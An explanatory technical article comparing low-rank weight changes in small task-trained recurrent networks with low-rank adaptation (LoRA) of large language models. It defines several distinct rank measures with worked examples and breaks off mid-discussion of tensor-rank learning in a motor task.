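# The rank of what training adds: weight changes in small recurrent networks and large models

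## Weight changes, singular values and the two lines of research

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the others. Subtracting the weights before training from the weights after it gives a matrix, a table of numbers that shows what training added. The rank of this matrix is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to build it. Researchers who train small networks on tasks borrowed from neuroscience laboratories have found that the matrix is close to one of very low rank. Researchers who adapt large language models have found that they can often force the matrix to have very low rank with little loss in performance. We need some linear algebra to ask precisely whether these two findings are the same result, and whether the rank stays low when a network has more to learn.

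### Weights, recurrence and gradient descent

Each unit in a network holds a number, its activity. A weight matrix $W$ turns one list of activities into another, and the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ sets how much of unit $j$'s activity reaches unit $i$. In a recurrent network the activities feed back into the units they came from. If the vector $x_t$ holds the state of all $N$ units at time step $t$, the simplest version of the rule is

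$$x_{t+1} = W\,\phi(x_t) + \text{input}_t ,$$

where $\phi$ squashes each activity into a fixed range (the usual choice, tanh, keeps it between −1 and 1). The output is a weighted sum of the squashed activities. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, the paper at the root of the small-network work, used a slower form of the rule, in which the state moves only part of the way to its new value at each step. In either form the same $W$ acts at every step. This lets the network hold on to information after the input has gone, and it also means that a slight change to $W$ can compound over time.

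Training starts from a loss, a number that grows with the network's errors. Gradient descent computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight, then moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers it:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W},$$

with a small step size $\eta$, thousands of times over. Practical variants such as Adam rescale the steps, but the outcome is still a sum of steps added to whatever was there at the start. So for any training run one can write

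$$W = W_0 + \Delta W ,$$

where $W_0$ stands for the starting weights and $\Delta W$ for the weight change. The split is bookkeeping and assumes nothing. It earns its keep when $\Delta W$ is small beside $W_0$, as Schuessler and colleagues observed in their networks, because then a look at the final $W$ mostly shows the starting weights again.

The update rule in gradient descent does not explicitly constrain the rank of the weight change. In a recurrent network of 256 units, it can change each of the 65,536 recurrent weights independently.

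### Rank and the singular value decomposition

The simplest kind of matrix is a column multiplied by a row:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&-2\\4&2&-4\\4&2&-4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The result is a rank-one matrix, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. The rank of any matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. An $N \times N$ matrix has rank at most $N$, and one filled with independent random numbers practically always has rank $N$.

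Exact rank is a brittle measure. Add a speck of noise to each entry of the matrix above and its rank jumps to three, although nothing of substance has changed. Training leaves plenty of such specks, so a useful description has to be graded. The singular value decomposition (SVD) supplies one. It writes any matrix as

$$M = s_1 u_1 v_1^\top + s_2 u_2 v_2^\top + s_3 u_3 v_3^\top + \dots, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge s_3 \ge \dots \ge 0 .$$

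The $u$'s are columns of length one, all perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the $v$'s. The strengths $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the singular values, and the exact rank is the number of them above zero.

Suppose that training a three-unit network had produced this weight change:

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}2.2&1.4&-1.6\\4.1&2.2&-3.8\\3.8&1.6&-4.4\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&-2\\4&2&-4\\4&2&-4\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.4&0.4\\0.1&0.2&0.2\\-0.2&-0.4&-0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

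The two matrices on the right are the rank-one parts from the SVD. Their singular values are 9 and 0.9, and the third singular value is zero, so the matrix has an exact rank of two but is nearly rank one. The matrix turns the input $(2, 1, -2)$ into $(9, 18, 18)$, which is nine times as long. It turns $(1, 2, 2)$ into $(1.8, 0.9, -1.8)$, which is 0.9 times as long, and it turns $(2, -2, 1)$ into zero. In each rank-one part, $v$ is the input pattern that the matrix responds to, $u$ is the output pattern it produces, and $s$ is the gain.

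The rank-one parts with the largest singular values are the leading directions, and the rest form the tail. Truncation means keeping the leading directions and deleting the tail. In the example, truncating to rank one gives the integer matrix and changes no entry by more than 0.4. Among all matrices of rank $r$, the truncated SVD has the smallest sum of squared differences from the original, and that sum equals the sum of the squared singular values in the tail. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) traces this theorem back to Schmidt in 1907 and to Eckart and Young in 1936. In the example, the tail's sum is $0.9^2 = 0.81$, against a total of $81.81$ for the whole matrix, so the leading direction accounts for 99% of the matrix's squared size.

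A share of 99% does not guarantee that the network still works. After truncation, the input $(1, 2, 2)$ produces no response from $\Delta W$, and if the task depends on telling that input apart from no input, the network needs the missing 1%. Hawes and Nolan (2026) give reason for this concern in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*. They applied the SVD to the whole trained matrix of networks that track a position and found that weak later directions correct errors made by the leading ones.

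It also matters which matrix one truncates. Adding a matrix of rank $r$ to a full-rank $N \times N$ matrix can lower its rank by at most $r$. So if a 256-unit network starts from a random, full-rank $W_0$ and training adds a $\Delta W$ of rank two, the final $W$ still has rank at least 254. The more informative test therefore removes only the smallest singular values of $\Delta W$ and adds the result to the unchanged $W_0$.

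Engineers care about low rank because it saves storage. A matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns has $d \times k$ entries, but if its rank is $r$, it can be stored as the product of a $d \times r$ matrix and an $r \times k$ matrix, which together have $r(d + k)$ entries. A 4096 by 4096 matrix of rank 16 can be stored as 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, less than 1% as many.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the transformer

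Large language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a network that starts with random weights learns to predict text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, using an enormous collection of text. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study from the AI company Thinking Machines, puts today's leading models at more than a trillion parameters and their pretraining data at tens of trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller and usually narrower dataset, such as questions with example answers, or arithmetic problems with a reward for the right result. For fine-tuning, $W_0$ means the pretrained weights, and $\Delta W$ means only what fine-tuning adds to them.

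Nearly all of these models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same structure. In the standard design, each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The attention module has four weight matrices (query, key, value and output), and the MLP has two, or three in some later designs. A language model therefore has a separate $\Delta W$ for each of these matrices in each layer, and their ranks can differ.

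Full fine-tuning can change all the weights freely, while low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the pretrained weights and wrote the change to a matrix as a product, $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$, but whatever values they take, the rank of $\Delta W$ cannot exceed $r$.

### Two findings

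In small networks, gradient descent can produce weight changes of approximately low rank even when nothing in the training requires it. Schuessler and colleagues trained recurrent networks on tasks such as remembering the sign of the most recent pulse on each of two input channels. The starting weights were random and of full rank, and training could change any of them. Yet a few singular values of the resulting $\Delta W$ stood out, and the networks still performed the tasks when only those leading directions were added to the starting weights. Schuessler and colleagues stress that this happened "despite the unconstrained nature of the learning algorithm".

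The fine-tuning finding is that adapting a model may require little freedom in how its weights change. Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on several language models, and that on GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices whose full rank is 12,288. Thinking Machines later found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank one, but learns less efficiently once the data exceed the capacity of the low-rank matrices.

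People understandably conflate the two lines of research, because both concern the same equation, with a large full-rank $W_0$ and a $\Delta W$ that needs few directions, and both suggest that learning a task means adding a few patterns to a network that already has very many. Hu and colleagues motivated LoRA with the hypothesis that weight updates during adaptation have a low "intrinsic rank". If that were so, LoRA would work because full fine-tuning would have stayed within the same rank limit anyway, and the recurrent networks would show the same process on a small scale.

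The recurrent-network and LoRA results differ in two ways, and the first is what was measured. Balzano and colleagues distinguish emergent low-rank structure, which appears without anyone imposing it, from enforced low-rank structure, which the designer builds in. The recurrent-network result concerns emergent structure, and the LoRA result concerns enforced structure. If unconstrained training yields a $\Delta W$ that still works when truncated to rank five, then a good rank-five change exists. But the existence of a good rank-five change does not imply that unconstrained training will find one, because many weight settings of a large network work well and the loss does not favor low rank.

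*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) examined a 7-billion-parameter model after full fine-tuning on large amounts of code and found weight changes of high rank. Low-rank solutions might still exist, as the paper notes, but its result shows that training does not typically find them. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that the two methods can perform similarly on a task and still produce structurally different weights.

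The other difference is what the starting weights already contained. A recurrent network's random weights contain no information about its task, so everything specific to the task has to come from training. The trained network still depends on those random weights, though. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled them after training, performance mostly collapsed. A pretrained language model already encodes grammar, facts and much of what the new task requires, and fine-tuning may need to do little more than make the model use it. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) directly support this reading in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, where they found that the longer a model had been pretrained, the fewer adjustable numbers it needed to learn a new task. A small $\Delta W$ in fine-tuning may therefore reflect how much pretraining had already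 done, more than how simple the task is. The closer counterpart of the small-network result would be the change that pretraining itself makes, from random weights to a working language model. LoRA takes the pretrained weights as given, so it provides no evidence about that change.

### The question of growth

Even if the low rank in small networks is real and has a general cause, it is unclear whether it would last when there is more to learn. Schuessler and colleagues trace it to tasks with few inputs and outputs, and they found that the number of directions a network needs depends strongly on the task. Each new task might need its own directions. At five per task, a 256-unit network would have room for 51 tasks before $\Delta W$ reached full rank. Or tasks might share directions because they share parts, such as holding a value in memory, and the rank would then climb more slowly or level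 off.

The answer also depends on network size. A rank of 100 is about two fifths of the maximum in a 256-unit network but less than 1% of the maximum in a matrix as wide as GPT-3's, so "stays small" can mean a fixed number of directions or a shrinking fraction of those available. The early evidence is mixed. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that larger pretrained models tended to need fewer adjustable numbers for a given task, while Biderman and colleagues found that the rank of the weight change in full fine-tuning rose as the model trained on more data.

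Experimenters know how many tasks they give a recurrent network, but nobody knows how many tasks a trillion tokens of text contain, so studies of language models have to use the amount and variety of the data as a proxy.

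## Different meanings of low rank

Researchers use "low rank" for at least six quantities, and for a single weight change $\Delta W$ one of these can equal 1 while another equals 1,000. Algebraic rank, effective rank and stable rank depend only on the singular values of $\Delta W$. Functional rank depends on how well the network performs after some of the singular components of $\Delta W$ are removed. Sufficient adapter rank and intrinsic dimension describe what training can achieve when the weight change is restricted, and both can be measured without examining the $\Delta W$ that unrestricted training produces.

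### The size of a matrix's parts

The algebraic rank is the exact rank from the previous section:

$$\text{rank}(\Delta W) = \#\{\,i : s_i > 0\,\}.$$

Training nearly always leaves it at the maximum.

Effective rank is the number of leading directions that it takes to reach a chosen share $p$ of the summed squared singular values:

$$r_p = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i \le k} s_i^2 \;\ge\; p \sum_{i} s_i^2 \Big\}.$$

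The squared singular values of a matrix have the same sum as its squared entries. A 90% effective rank of 50 therefore means that a rank-50 matrix can approximate $\Delta W$ with a total squared error of at most a tenth of that sum. Papers often call the captured share the explained variance. There is no standard value for $p$. Biderman and colleagues used 90%, while *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026), a study of how to edit facts in a small language model, used 95%.

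Stable rank needs no threshold. It divides the squared size of the whole matrix by that of its strongest direction:

$$r_{\text{stable}} = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_1^2}.$$

If $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the stable rank is $k$. However, one dominant singular value can make the stable rank small even when many other directions contribute. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 100 and 99 singular values of 10 has a stable rank of just under 2 but a 90% effective rank of 81.

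"Effective rank" also refers to a formula that Roy and Vetterli published in 2007 and that *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* uses. The formula divides each singular value by the sum of all of them, treats the results $q_i$ as probabilities, and computes the exponential of their entropy, $\exp(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i)$. It doesn't square the singular values, so weak directions have more influence than they would with squared values. Its results are not comparable with those from a 90% threshold, so "entropy-based effective rank" is a clearer name.

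### A worked example

Take a 1000 × 1000 weight change with one singular value of 10 and 999 singular values of 0.5. All of them are above zero, so the algebraic rank is 1000. The squared singular values add up to

$$10^2 + 999 \times 0.5^2 = 349.75,$$

and dividing by $10^2$ gives a stable rank of about 3.5. To reach 90% of the total, the leading directions have to supply 314.8. The strongest one supplies 100, and each of the others adds only 0.25, so it takes another 860 of them. The 90% effective rank is 861. With a threshold of 50% it would be 301, with a threshold of 25% it would be 1, and the entropy-based formula gives about 961.

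The functional rank of this same matrix could be 1 if the rest of the network responds only to the amount of activity along the first output pattern. The other 999 output patterns are perpendicular to the first, so deleting those directions would not affect the rest of the network. But if the rest of the network relied on all 1,000 output patterns about equally, the functional rank could be close to 1,000. The singular values are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only singular values gives the same result for both.

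### How noise produces a long tail

A tail like the one in the example can arise without any learned structure. Suppose training adds one real pattern, a rank-one matrix whose entries are all 0.01 or −0.01, and each entry also gets an independent random error with a standard deviation of about 0.016. Such errors are plausible because gradient descent usually estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, and the sampling errors in one batch are largely unrelated to those in the next.

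Entry by entry, the error is larger than the pattern, but the pattern has a much larger effect on an input that matches it. For that input, the 1,000 terms that each unit adds up all have the same sign, and the pattern's singular value is $0.01 \times 1000 = 10$. The errors have random signs and mostly cancel, so their typical singular value grows only with the square root of the width and is $0.016 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.5$. Because they favor no direction, the errors spread across all 1,000.

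Each of these noise directions is weak, but together they outweigh the pattern. The million squared errors add up to about 250, against 100 for the squared entries of the pattern. A measure based on shares of the total therefore mostly counts noise. (The worked example simplifies by making all the weak singular values equal. Those of a real random matrix would run from near zero to about 1, and the 90% effective rank would be about 450.)

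The 90% effective rank also depends on the width of the matrix. If the matrix were 4,000 units wide, with a pattern and errors of the same size per entry, the 90% effective rank would rise to about 1,800, while the stable rank would stay at 3.5. There would still be only one learned pattern, so a higher effective rank in a wider model is weak evidence that the model learned more patterns.

Biderman and colleagues encountered this problem with a real model. Adding weak random noise to a weight matrix gave them spectra (lists of singular values) much like those of full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had done more than add noise, because the model had become better at programming, but they could not tell from the spectrum how much of the change caused the improvement.

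### The effect of deleting parts

Functional rank tests the network itself. Schuessler and colleagues defined it as the smallest number $R$ of leading directions of $\Delta W$ that brings the loss, without any further training, below 5% of its initial value:

$$r_{\text{func}} = \min\big\{R : L\big(W_0 + \Delta W^{(R)}\big) < 0.05\, L_0 \big\}.$$

The cutoff is a choice here as well, and 5% is fairly lenient. If training lowers a squared error from 1 to 0.0001, a truncated network with an error of 0.04 passes the test, even though that is 400 times the full network's error. A task that requires precision could therefore have a low functional rank by this definition and still depend on the components that truncation removes.

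Functional rank also depends on the order of the SVD, which sorts directions by size. If the task depends only on the fortieth direction, the functional rank is 40, even though a rank-one matrix containing just that direction would work. The truncated matrix is the closest matrix of its rank to the original, but it may not perform best. The functional rank is therefore an upper limit on the smallest rank that could meet the same standard, and the true minimum may be much lower.

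### What a constrained search can find

Sufficient adapter rank comes from a series of training runs. One fine-tunes the model with LoRA at rank 1, 2, 4 and so on, fine-tunes it once more with all weights free, and looks for the smallest rank that gives an equally good score:

$$r_{\text{suff}} = \min\{\,r : \text{score}(\text{LoRA at rank } r) \ge \text{score}(\text{full fine-tuning}) - \varepsilon \,\},$$

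where $\varepsilon$ allows for random variation between runs. The answer belongs to the whole training setup. Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3 to turn questions into database queries, a task on which full fine-tuning reached 73.8% accuracy. Rank-one adapters on the query and value matrices reached 73.4%. With adapters on the query matrices alone, accuracy never got above 70.5%, even at rank 64. Rank one was enough in one setup, and in the other no rank that they tried was.

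A LoRA adapter's rank sets the maximum rank of the weight change, but the trained change can have a much lower effective rank. LoRA multiplies the product $BA$ by a constant, $\alpha/r$, before adding it to the pretrained weights. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, adapters with a permitted rank of 768 ended with an entropy-based effective rank under 100 when $\alpha$ was fixed at 8, and above 100 when $\alpha$ grew in proportion to $r$.

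Intrinsic dimension drops matrices altogether and puts every weight of the network into one long list $\theta$ of $D$ numbers. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced it with a toy problem. Take 1,000 numbers and require the first hundred to sum to 1, the second hundred to sum to 2, and so on up to 10. There are ten requirements, so from any solution one can move in 990 independent directions without breaking any of them. Li and colleagues define the intrinsic dimension as what is left over:

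$$d_{\text{int}} = D - s = 1000 - 990 = 10,$$

where $s$ is the dimension of the set of solutions.

Nobody can calculate $s$ for a real network, so Li and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension by training. They pick $d$ random directions in the space of all weights and let training move only along those:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P z ,$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the starting weights, $P$ is a fixed random matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, and $z$ holds the $d$ numbers that training may adjust. Then they raise $d$ until solutions appear. The method works for the same reason that a random line in a room almost always crosses a given (endless) plane: one dimension plus two is enough to fill three. In the toy problem, ten random dimensions plus the 990 of the solution set fill 1,000, and solutions did appear at $d = 10$. For solution sets that curve, there is no guarantee that the two will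 meet.

The number is informative only if the directions are random, because somebody who already knew a solution could choose the straight line from $\theta_0$ to it, and every problem would then need one coordinate. Random directions are chosen without knowledge of a solution, which is also why Aghajanyan and colleagues treat their measured values as upper bounds and expect the true ones to be much lower.

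Intrinsic dimension also depends on a threshold. Li and colleagues first tried to match the performance of ordinary training exactly, but the estimate then varied widely and could come close to $D$ itself. They settled for 90% of ordinary performance, and Aghajanyan and colleagues adopted the same standard for fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, the restricted model has to reach 76.5%. On a task with two equally common answers, where guessing gets 50%, that is only about three quarters of the improvement over guessing. Researchers studying LoRA usually look for parity with full fine-tuning, so intrinsic dimension and sufficient adapter rank are usually measured against different standards of success.

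### Few free numbers and low rank

Small intrinsic dimension and low matrix rank do not imply each other, although both seem to mean that a change is simple. Two examples with 4096 × 4096 matrices show this.

A search with only one dimension can still produce a weight change of the highest possible rank. If the only changes allowed are $\Delta W = cG$, where $G$ is a fixed random matrix with no zero entries, training can adjust only the number $c$. But $G$ practically always has the maximum rank, 4096, and so does $cG$ for any nonzero $c$.

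Now allow any rank-one matrix. It is a column of 4,096 numbers multiplied by a row of 4,096 numbers. Doubling the column and halving the row leaves the product the same, which removes one degree of freedom and leaves

$$4096 + 4096 - 1 = 8191 .$$

So even a rank-one change has thousands of degrees of freedom. In general, the set of $d \times k$ matrices of rank $r$ has $r(d + k - r)$ degrees of freedom.

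Published methods differ in whether they keep the number of trainable values small or the rank of the weight change low. Aghajanyan and colleagues needed only about 200 coordinates to adapt RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights, to recognize paraphrases. Each coordinate moves weights throughout the network in a random pattern, so the change to a typical weight matrix would have full or nearly full rank. Hu and colleagues could use rank-one adapters on GPT-3, but these had 4.7 million trainable numbers in total, because each of the 96 layers needed one adapter for the query matrix and one for the value matrix.

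Yet the literature has often conflated the two ideas. Hu and colleagues took inspiration for their "intrinsic rank" hypothesis from the low intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning. The analogy was fruitful, but the earlier result is not evidence for the hypothesis. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* later went further, crediting Aghajanyan and colleagues with arguing that the fine-tuning update has low intrinsic rank, although their measurement was a count of coordinates.

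### From "a low-rank change is enough" to "training makes one"

A similar slip occurs between sufficient adapter rank and the rank of the change that full fine-tuning makes. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Full fine-tuning reaches a certain score on a task.
2. Training restricted to rank $r$ reaches the same score.
3. So some change of rank $r$ is enough for the task.
4. Unrestricted training ends at a change of this kind.
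5. So the $\Delta W$ of full fine-tuning has a rank of about $r$.

Steps 1 and 2 are measurements, and step 3 follows from them. Step 4 does not follow from the first three, because a good low-rank change can exist without gradient descent converging to it.

Training can produce a weight change of much higher rank than the task requires. Suppose, in an artificial task, that the loss depends only on the sum of the diagonal entries of a 1000 × 1000 weight change, and that the target for this sum is 1,000. A rank-one change with 1,000 in one diagonal entry and zeros everywhere else is enough. But gradient descent, starting from no change, raises all the diagonal entries equally, because each has the same influence on the loss. It ends at the identity matrix, which has rank 1000. This is the solution nearest to the starting point, as measured by the sum of squared entries, which is 1,000 for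 the identity matrix and 1,000,000 for the rank-one change.

This result does not come from noise, and truncation does not undo it. All the singular values equal 1, so the stable rank is 1000. Keeping $R$ directions gives a diagonal sum of $R$, and the loss drops below 5% of its initial value only when $R$ reaches 777. The functional rank is therefore 777, although the sufficient rank is 1.

Step 4 may still hold on real tasks. It would hold if gradient descent tended to produce low-rank changes for some general reason, and there are good arguments that it does in certain settings. But such arguments have to come from studying gradient descent, not from the success of LoRA, because LoRA only allows low-rank changes.

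For further support, Hu and colleagues trained adapters at rank 8 and rank 64 and compared the directions each had learned. The strongest direction overlapped substantially between the two, but most of the others did not. They suggested that these other directions may contain mostly accumulated random noise, and concluded that "the adaptation matrix can indeed have a very low rank". This is decent evidence that LoRA has little use for extra rank on those tasks. But both changes came from LoRA, so the comparison neither strengthens nor weakens step 4. Hu and colleagues also warn against expecting a small rank to work everywhere, which bears on step 2. Their example is a task in a different language from the one used in pretraining.

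*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports both kinds of measurement for one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The model was RoBERTa-base, whose attention matrices are 768 units wide. LoRA at rank one reached 86.8% accuracy and full fine-tuning reached 87.5%, so a rank-one change was nearly enough. But the change that full fine-tuning made had an entropy-based effective rank consistently above 400, which could not have been inferred from how well rank one worked.

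It would be equally wrong to conclude that the model needed those 400 directions. In the worked example, the same formula gives 961 for a matrix that may contain a single useful pattern. Finding out how many directions mattered would require truncating the weight change from full fine-tuning and testing the model again. Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that, in their own results, reconstructing the weights takes a higher rank than doing the task.

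The effective rank of the weight change from full fine-tuning can also vary while the model's behavior stays much the same. Iofinova and Alistarh trained a small transformer, 256 units wide, on invented facts and then fine-tuned it to change some of them. The 95% effective rank of the change was below 40 for a single altered fact and much higher for ten. When they let only some of the layers change, the rank for ten facts fell, in some cases by a factor of ten, and the edits still succeeded. LoRA could make ten identical edits at rank 32 but needed rank 64 for ten different ones. Iofinova and Alistarh concluded that the measured rank of full fine-tuning is not a helpful guide to choosing a rank for LoRA.

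None of this counts against LoRA as a method, since an engineer who wants to save memory needs step 3 but not step 5. The failed inference matters to anyone who wants to cite LoRA as evidence of how networks learn without restrictions.

### Truncating the weights and truncating the change

The meaning of a low rank also depends on whether $\Delta W$ or $W$ is truncated. Truncating $\Delta W$ shows how much of the weight change from training the network needs if it keeps all of its starting weights. Truncating $W$ shows how many directions the trained network needs in total, whether they came from training or from the starting weights.

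A weight change $\Delta W$ can be low rank even when the trained weights $W$ are not. Suppose the weight change from the worked example is added to random starting weights whose singular values run up to 40. The learned pattern has a strength of 10, so it is weaker than hundreds of the random directions and does not stand out in the spectrum of $W$. Truncating $W$ to its ten leading directions would keep ten almost entirely random directions and discard nearly all of what the network had learned, whereas truncating $\Delta W$ to one direction would keep the pattern.

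A low functional rank for $\Delta W$ therefore does not mean that the trained network uses only a few directions, because it may still rely on its starting weights. The two tests are equivalent only if the starting weights are zero, and Schuessler and colleagues trained some networks this way to isolate the learned structure. The tests are never equivalent for a pretrained language model, and the spectrum of $W$ is little guide to fine-tuning. In one matrix that Biderman and colleagues examined, the 90% effective rank of $W$ was about 2,000 out of 4,096 both before and after training.

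### Measures used in the main studies

| Study | Measure | Applied to | Standard | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuessler and colleagues | Functional rank | $\Delta W$ of unrestricted training, with $W_0$ kept | Loss below 5% of its initial value | Effect of deleting parts |
| Hawes and Nolan | Truncation of the trained matrix | $W$ | Error in the tracked position | Effect of deleting parts |
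| Li and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension | All weights together, from a random start | 90% of ordinary performance | Reach of a constrained search |
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension | All weights together, from a pretrained start | 90% of full fine-tuning's performance | Reach of a constrained search |
| Hu and colleagues | Sufficient adapter rank | LoRA on attention matrices | Score compared with full fine-tuning | Reach of a constrained search |
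| Thinking Machines | Sufficient adapter rank | LoRA | Learning compared with full fine-tuning | Reach of a constrained search |
| Biderman and colleagues | Effective rank | $\Delta W$ of full fine-tuning | 90% of summed squared singular values | Size of the parts |
| *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* | Entropy-based effective rank | $\Delta W$ of full fine-tuning and of LoRA | No threshold | Size of the parts |
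| Iofinova and Alistarh | Effective rank | $\Delta W$ of full fine-tuning | 95% of the change | Size of the parts |

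## Low-rank weight changes in small task-trained recurrent networks

Neuroscientists designed networks with low-rank connections before they knew that training could produce them. In *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) studied networks whose recurrent weights were the sum of a random matrix and a designed low-rank matrix. The activity of these networks stays within a few dimensions, and their behavior follows from the geometry of the patterns that make up the low-rank matrix. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used this to work out the smallest structure that could carry out particular computations. Gradient descent might still change the weights in hundreds of directions, even when a few patterns are enough to solve the task. Schuessler and colleagues tested what happens when training is free to change every weight.

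### Three laboratory tasks

They trained networks of 256 tanh units on three tasks from the neuroscience literature. In the flip-flop task, brief positive or negative pulses arrive on two channels at random intervals, and the network has to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each channel. In the context-dependent decision task, the network receives two noisy signals at once and a cue that marks one as relevant. After a short delay, it has to report whether the relevant signal was positive or negative on average. In the delayed-discrimination task, two pulses of different heights arrive one after the other, and after another delay the network has to indicate which was higher.

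The optimizer, Adam, could adjust the input and output weights as well as the recurrent ones, so changes in the input and output weights might have accounted for part of the learning and made the recurrent change look simpler. To check this, Schuessler and colleagues also trained the recurrent weights alone. They got similar results, except that delayed-discrimination networks with weak starting weights failed to learn. Plain gradient descent also gave similar results but took longer.

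A parameter $g$ sets the strength of the starting weights, which are random numbers with a standard deviation of $g/\sqrt{N}$. At $g = 0$ the network has no recurrent connections before training, so $W$ and $\Delta W$ are the same matrix. For this case, Schuessler and colleagues truncated $\Delta W$ at one rank after another and measured the loss on 512 new trials:

| Task | Input channels | Output channels | Rank at which the loss drops to zero |
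|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Context-dependent decision | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Delayed discrimination | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Six singular values stood out from the rest in both the context-dependent and the delayed-discrimination networks, but the context-dependent network needed only four of the six corresponding directions. The singular values alone would therefore not have given these ranks.

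The number of channels doesn't predict the rank either, since delayed discrimination has the fewest channels and the highest rank. Its rank may be higher than the flip-flop task's because its network has to store a height that can take any value in a range, while the flip-flop network only has to store signs, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. Schuessler and colleagues called for a measure of a task's own dimension that would not depend on how a particular network solves it. Without such a measure, it is hard to predict the rank for a new task from its description.

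When the networks started with random recurrent weights, $\Delta W$ again had a few large singular values and a long tail of smaller ones. The functional rank, averaged over five networks for each setting, was between 2 and 10 for all three tasks and all strengths of the starting weights. A rank of 10 is less than 4% of the 256 directions available.

This is good evidence that unrestricted training can produce a low-rank change. The experimenters knew the weights exactly, and they tested the leading directions by running the network. The result does not depend on the lenient 5% cutoff for functional rank, because at $g = 0$ the loss fell to about zero. The choice of tasks is the weaker point, because all three have only a few channels and a simple answer.

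### From pulses to movie reviews

To test whether the finding held outside such tasks, Schuessler and colleagues trained a network to judge whether sentences from movie reviews were positive or negative. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, forgets and passes on. It had two layers of 256 units and was trained on 6,920 sentences averaging about 20 words. The network received each word as a list of 100 numbers from GloVe, a set of word representations that other researchers had trained on text.

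The four sets of recurrent weights in each LSTM layer stack into a 1,024-by-256 matrix, whose rank can be at most 256. Schuessler and colleagues truncated three matrices of this shape at once, the recurrent weights of both layers and the weights leading from the first layer to the second. Ten directions per matrix were enough to reach the final accuracy when they truncated only the weight changes and kept the random starting weights. When they truncated the trained weights $W$ instead, they needed more than half of the 256 directions to come close to that accuracy.

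Training changed the weights only slightly, so most of $W$ was still the random starting matrix, and the trained network relied on it. Schuessler and colleagues point out that this could save storage. A rank-ten change to one of these matrices takes 12,800 numbers instead of 262,144, and a computer can regenerate the random part from the seed of its random number generator.

The LSTM experiment was a modest first step from toy tasks toward language. Its input was real text, but its output was still a choice between two answers. The network also did not have to learn word meanings from scratch, because the GloVe representations already carried much of that information and stayed fixed during training.

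For the same network and task, the rank of the weight change could also depend on the training settings. Schuessler and colleagues had chosen a learning rate low enough for the loss to fall smoothly. At higher rates, the loss curve became rugged, the weight change replaced the starting weights instead of slightly adjusting them, and its effective rank was much higher. One reason is that if training erases $W_0$, then $\Delta W = W - W_0$ has to contain $-W_0$, which has full rank no matter how simple the learned part is. Schuessler and colleagues add that penalties on large weights may also affect the result.

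### The path of the weights through training

A comparison of the weights before and after training leaves out everything in between. Training might try out many patterns and discard most of them, or it might adjust the same few patterns from beginning to end. Pellegrino, Cayco-Gajic and Chadwick (2023), in *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics*, addressed this by stacking the weight matrices from successive trials like the pages of a book. The stack is a tensor, a block of numbers with three indices: the receiving unit $i$, the sending unit $j$ and the trial $k$. Its tensor rank is the smallest $R$ for which one can write

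$$W_{ij}^{(k)} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} c_r^{(k)}\, a_{r,i}\, b_{r,j} .$$

Here $a_r$ and $b_r$ define a rank-one pattern that stays the same throughout training, and $c_r^{(k)}$ is the strength of that pattern on trial $k$. Training can change the strengths but cannot add new patterns.

A low tensor rank is therefore a stronger condition than a low rank on every trial. If the tensor has rank five, the weight matrix on each trial has rank at most five. But if the weight matrix always has rank one and switches to an unrelated pattern on each of 100 trials, the tensor has rank 100.

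Pellegrino and colleagues trained a recurrent network, with no restriction on its weights, to push a simulated hand to a target as fast as possible. The network received the target as input during a preparation period and then had to complete the movement without further input. After this training, they ran 50 ordinary trials, then 100 trials in a force field that pushed the hand sideways, with more force the faster the hand moved, and finally 100 trials with the force field off again. Learning continued to change the weights during the force-field trials and the trials that followed.

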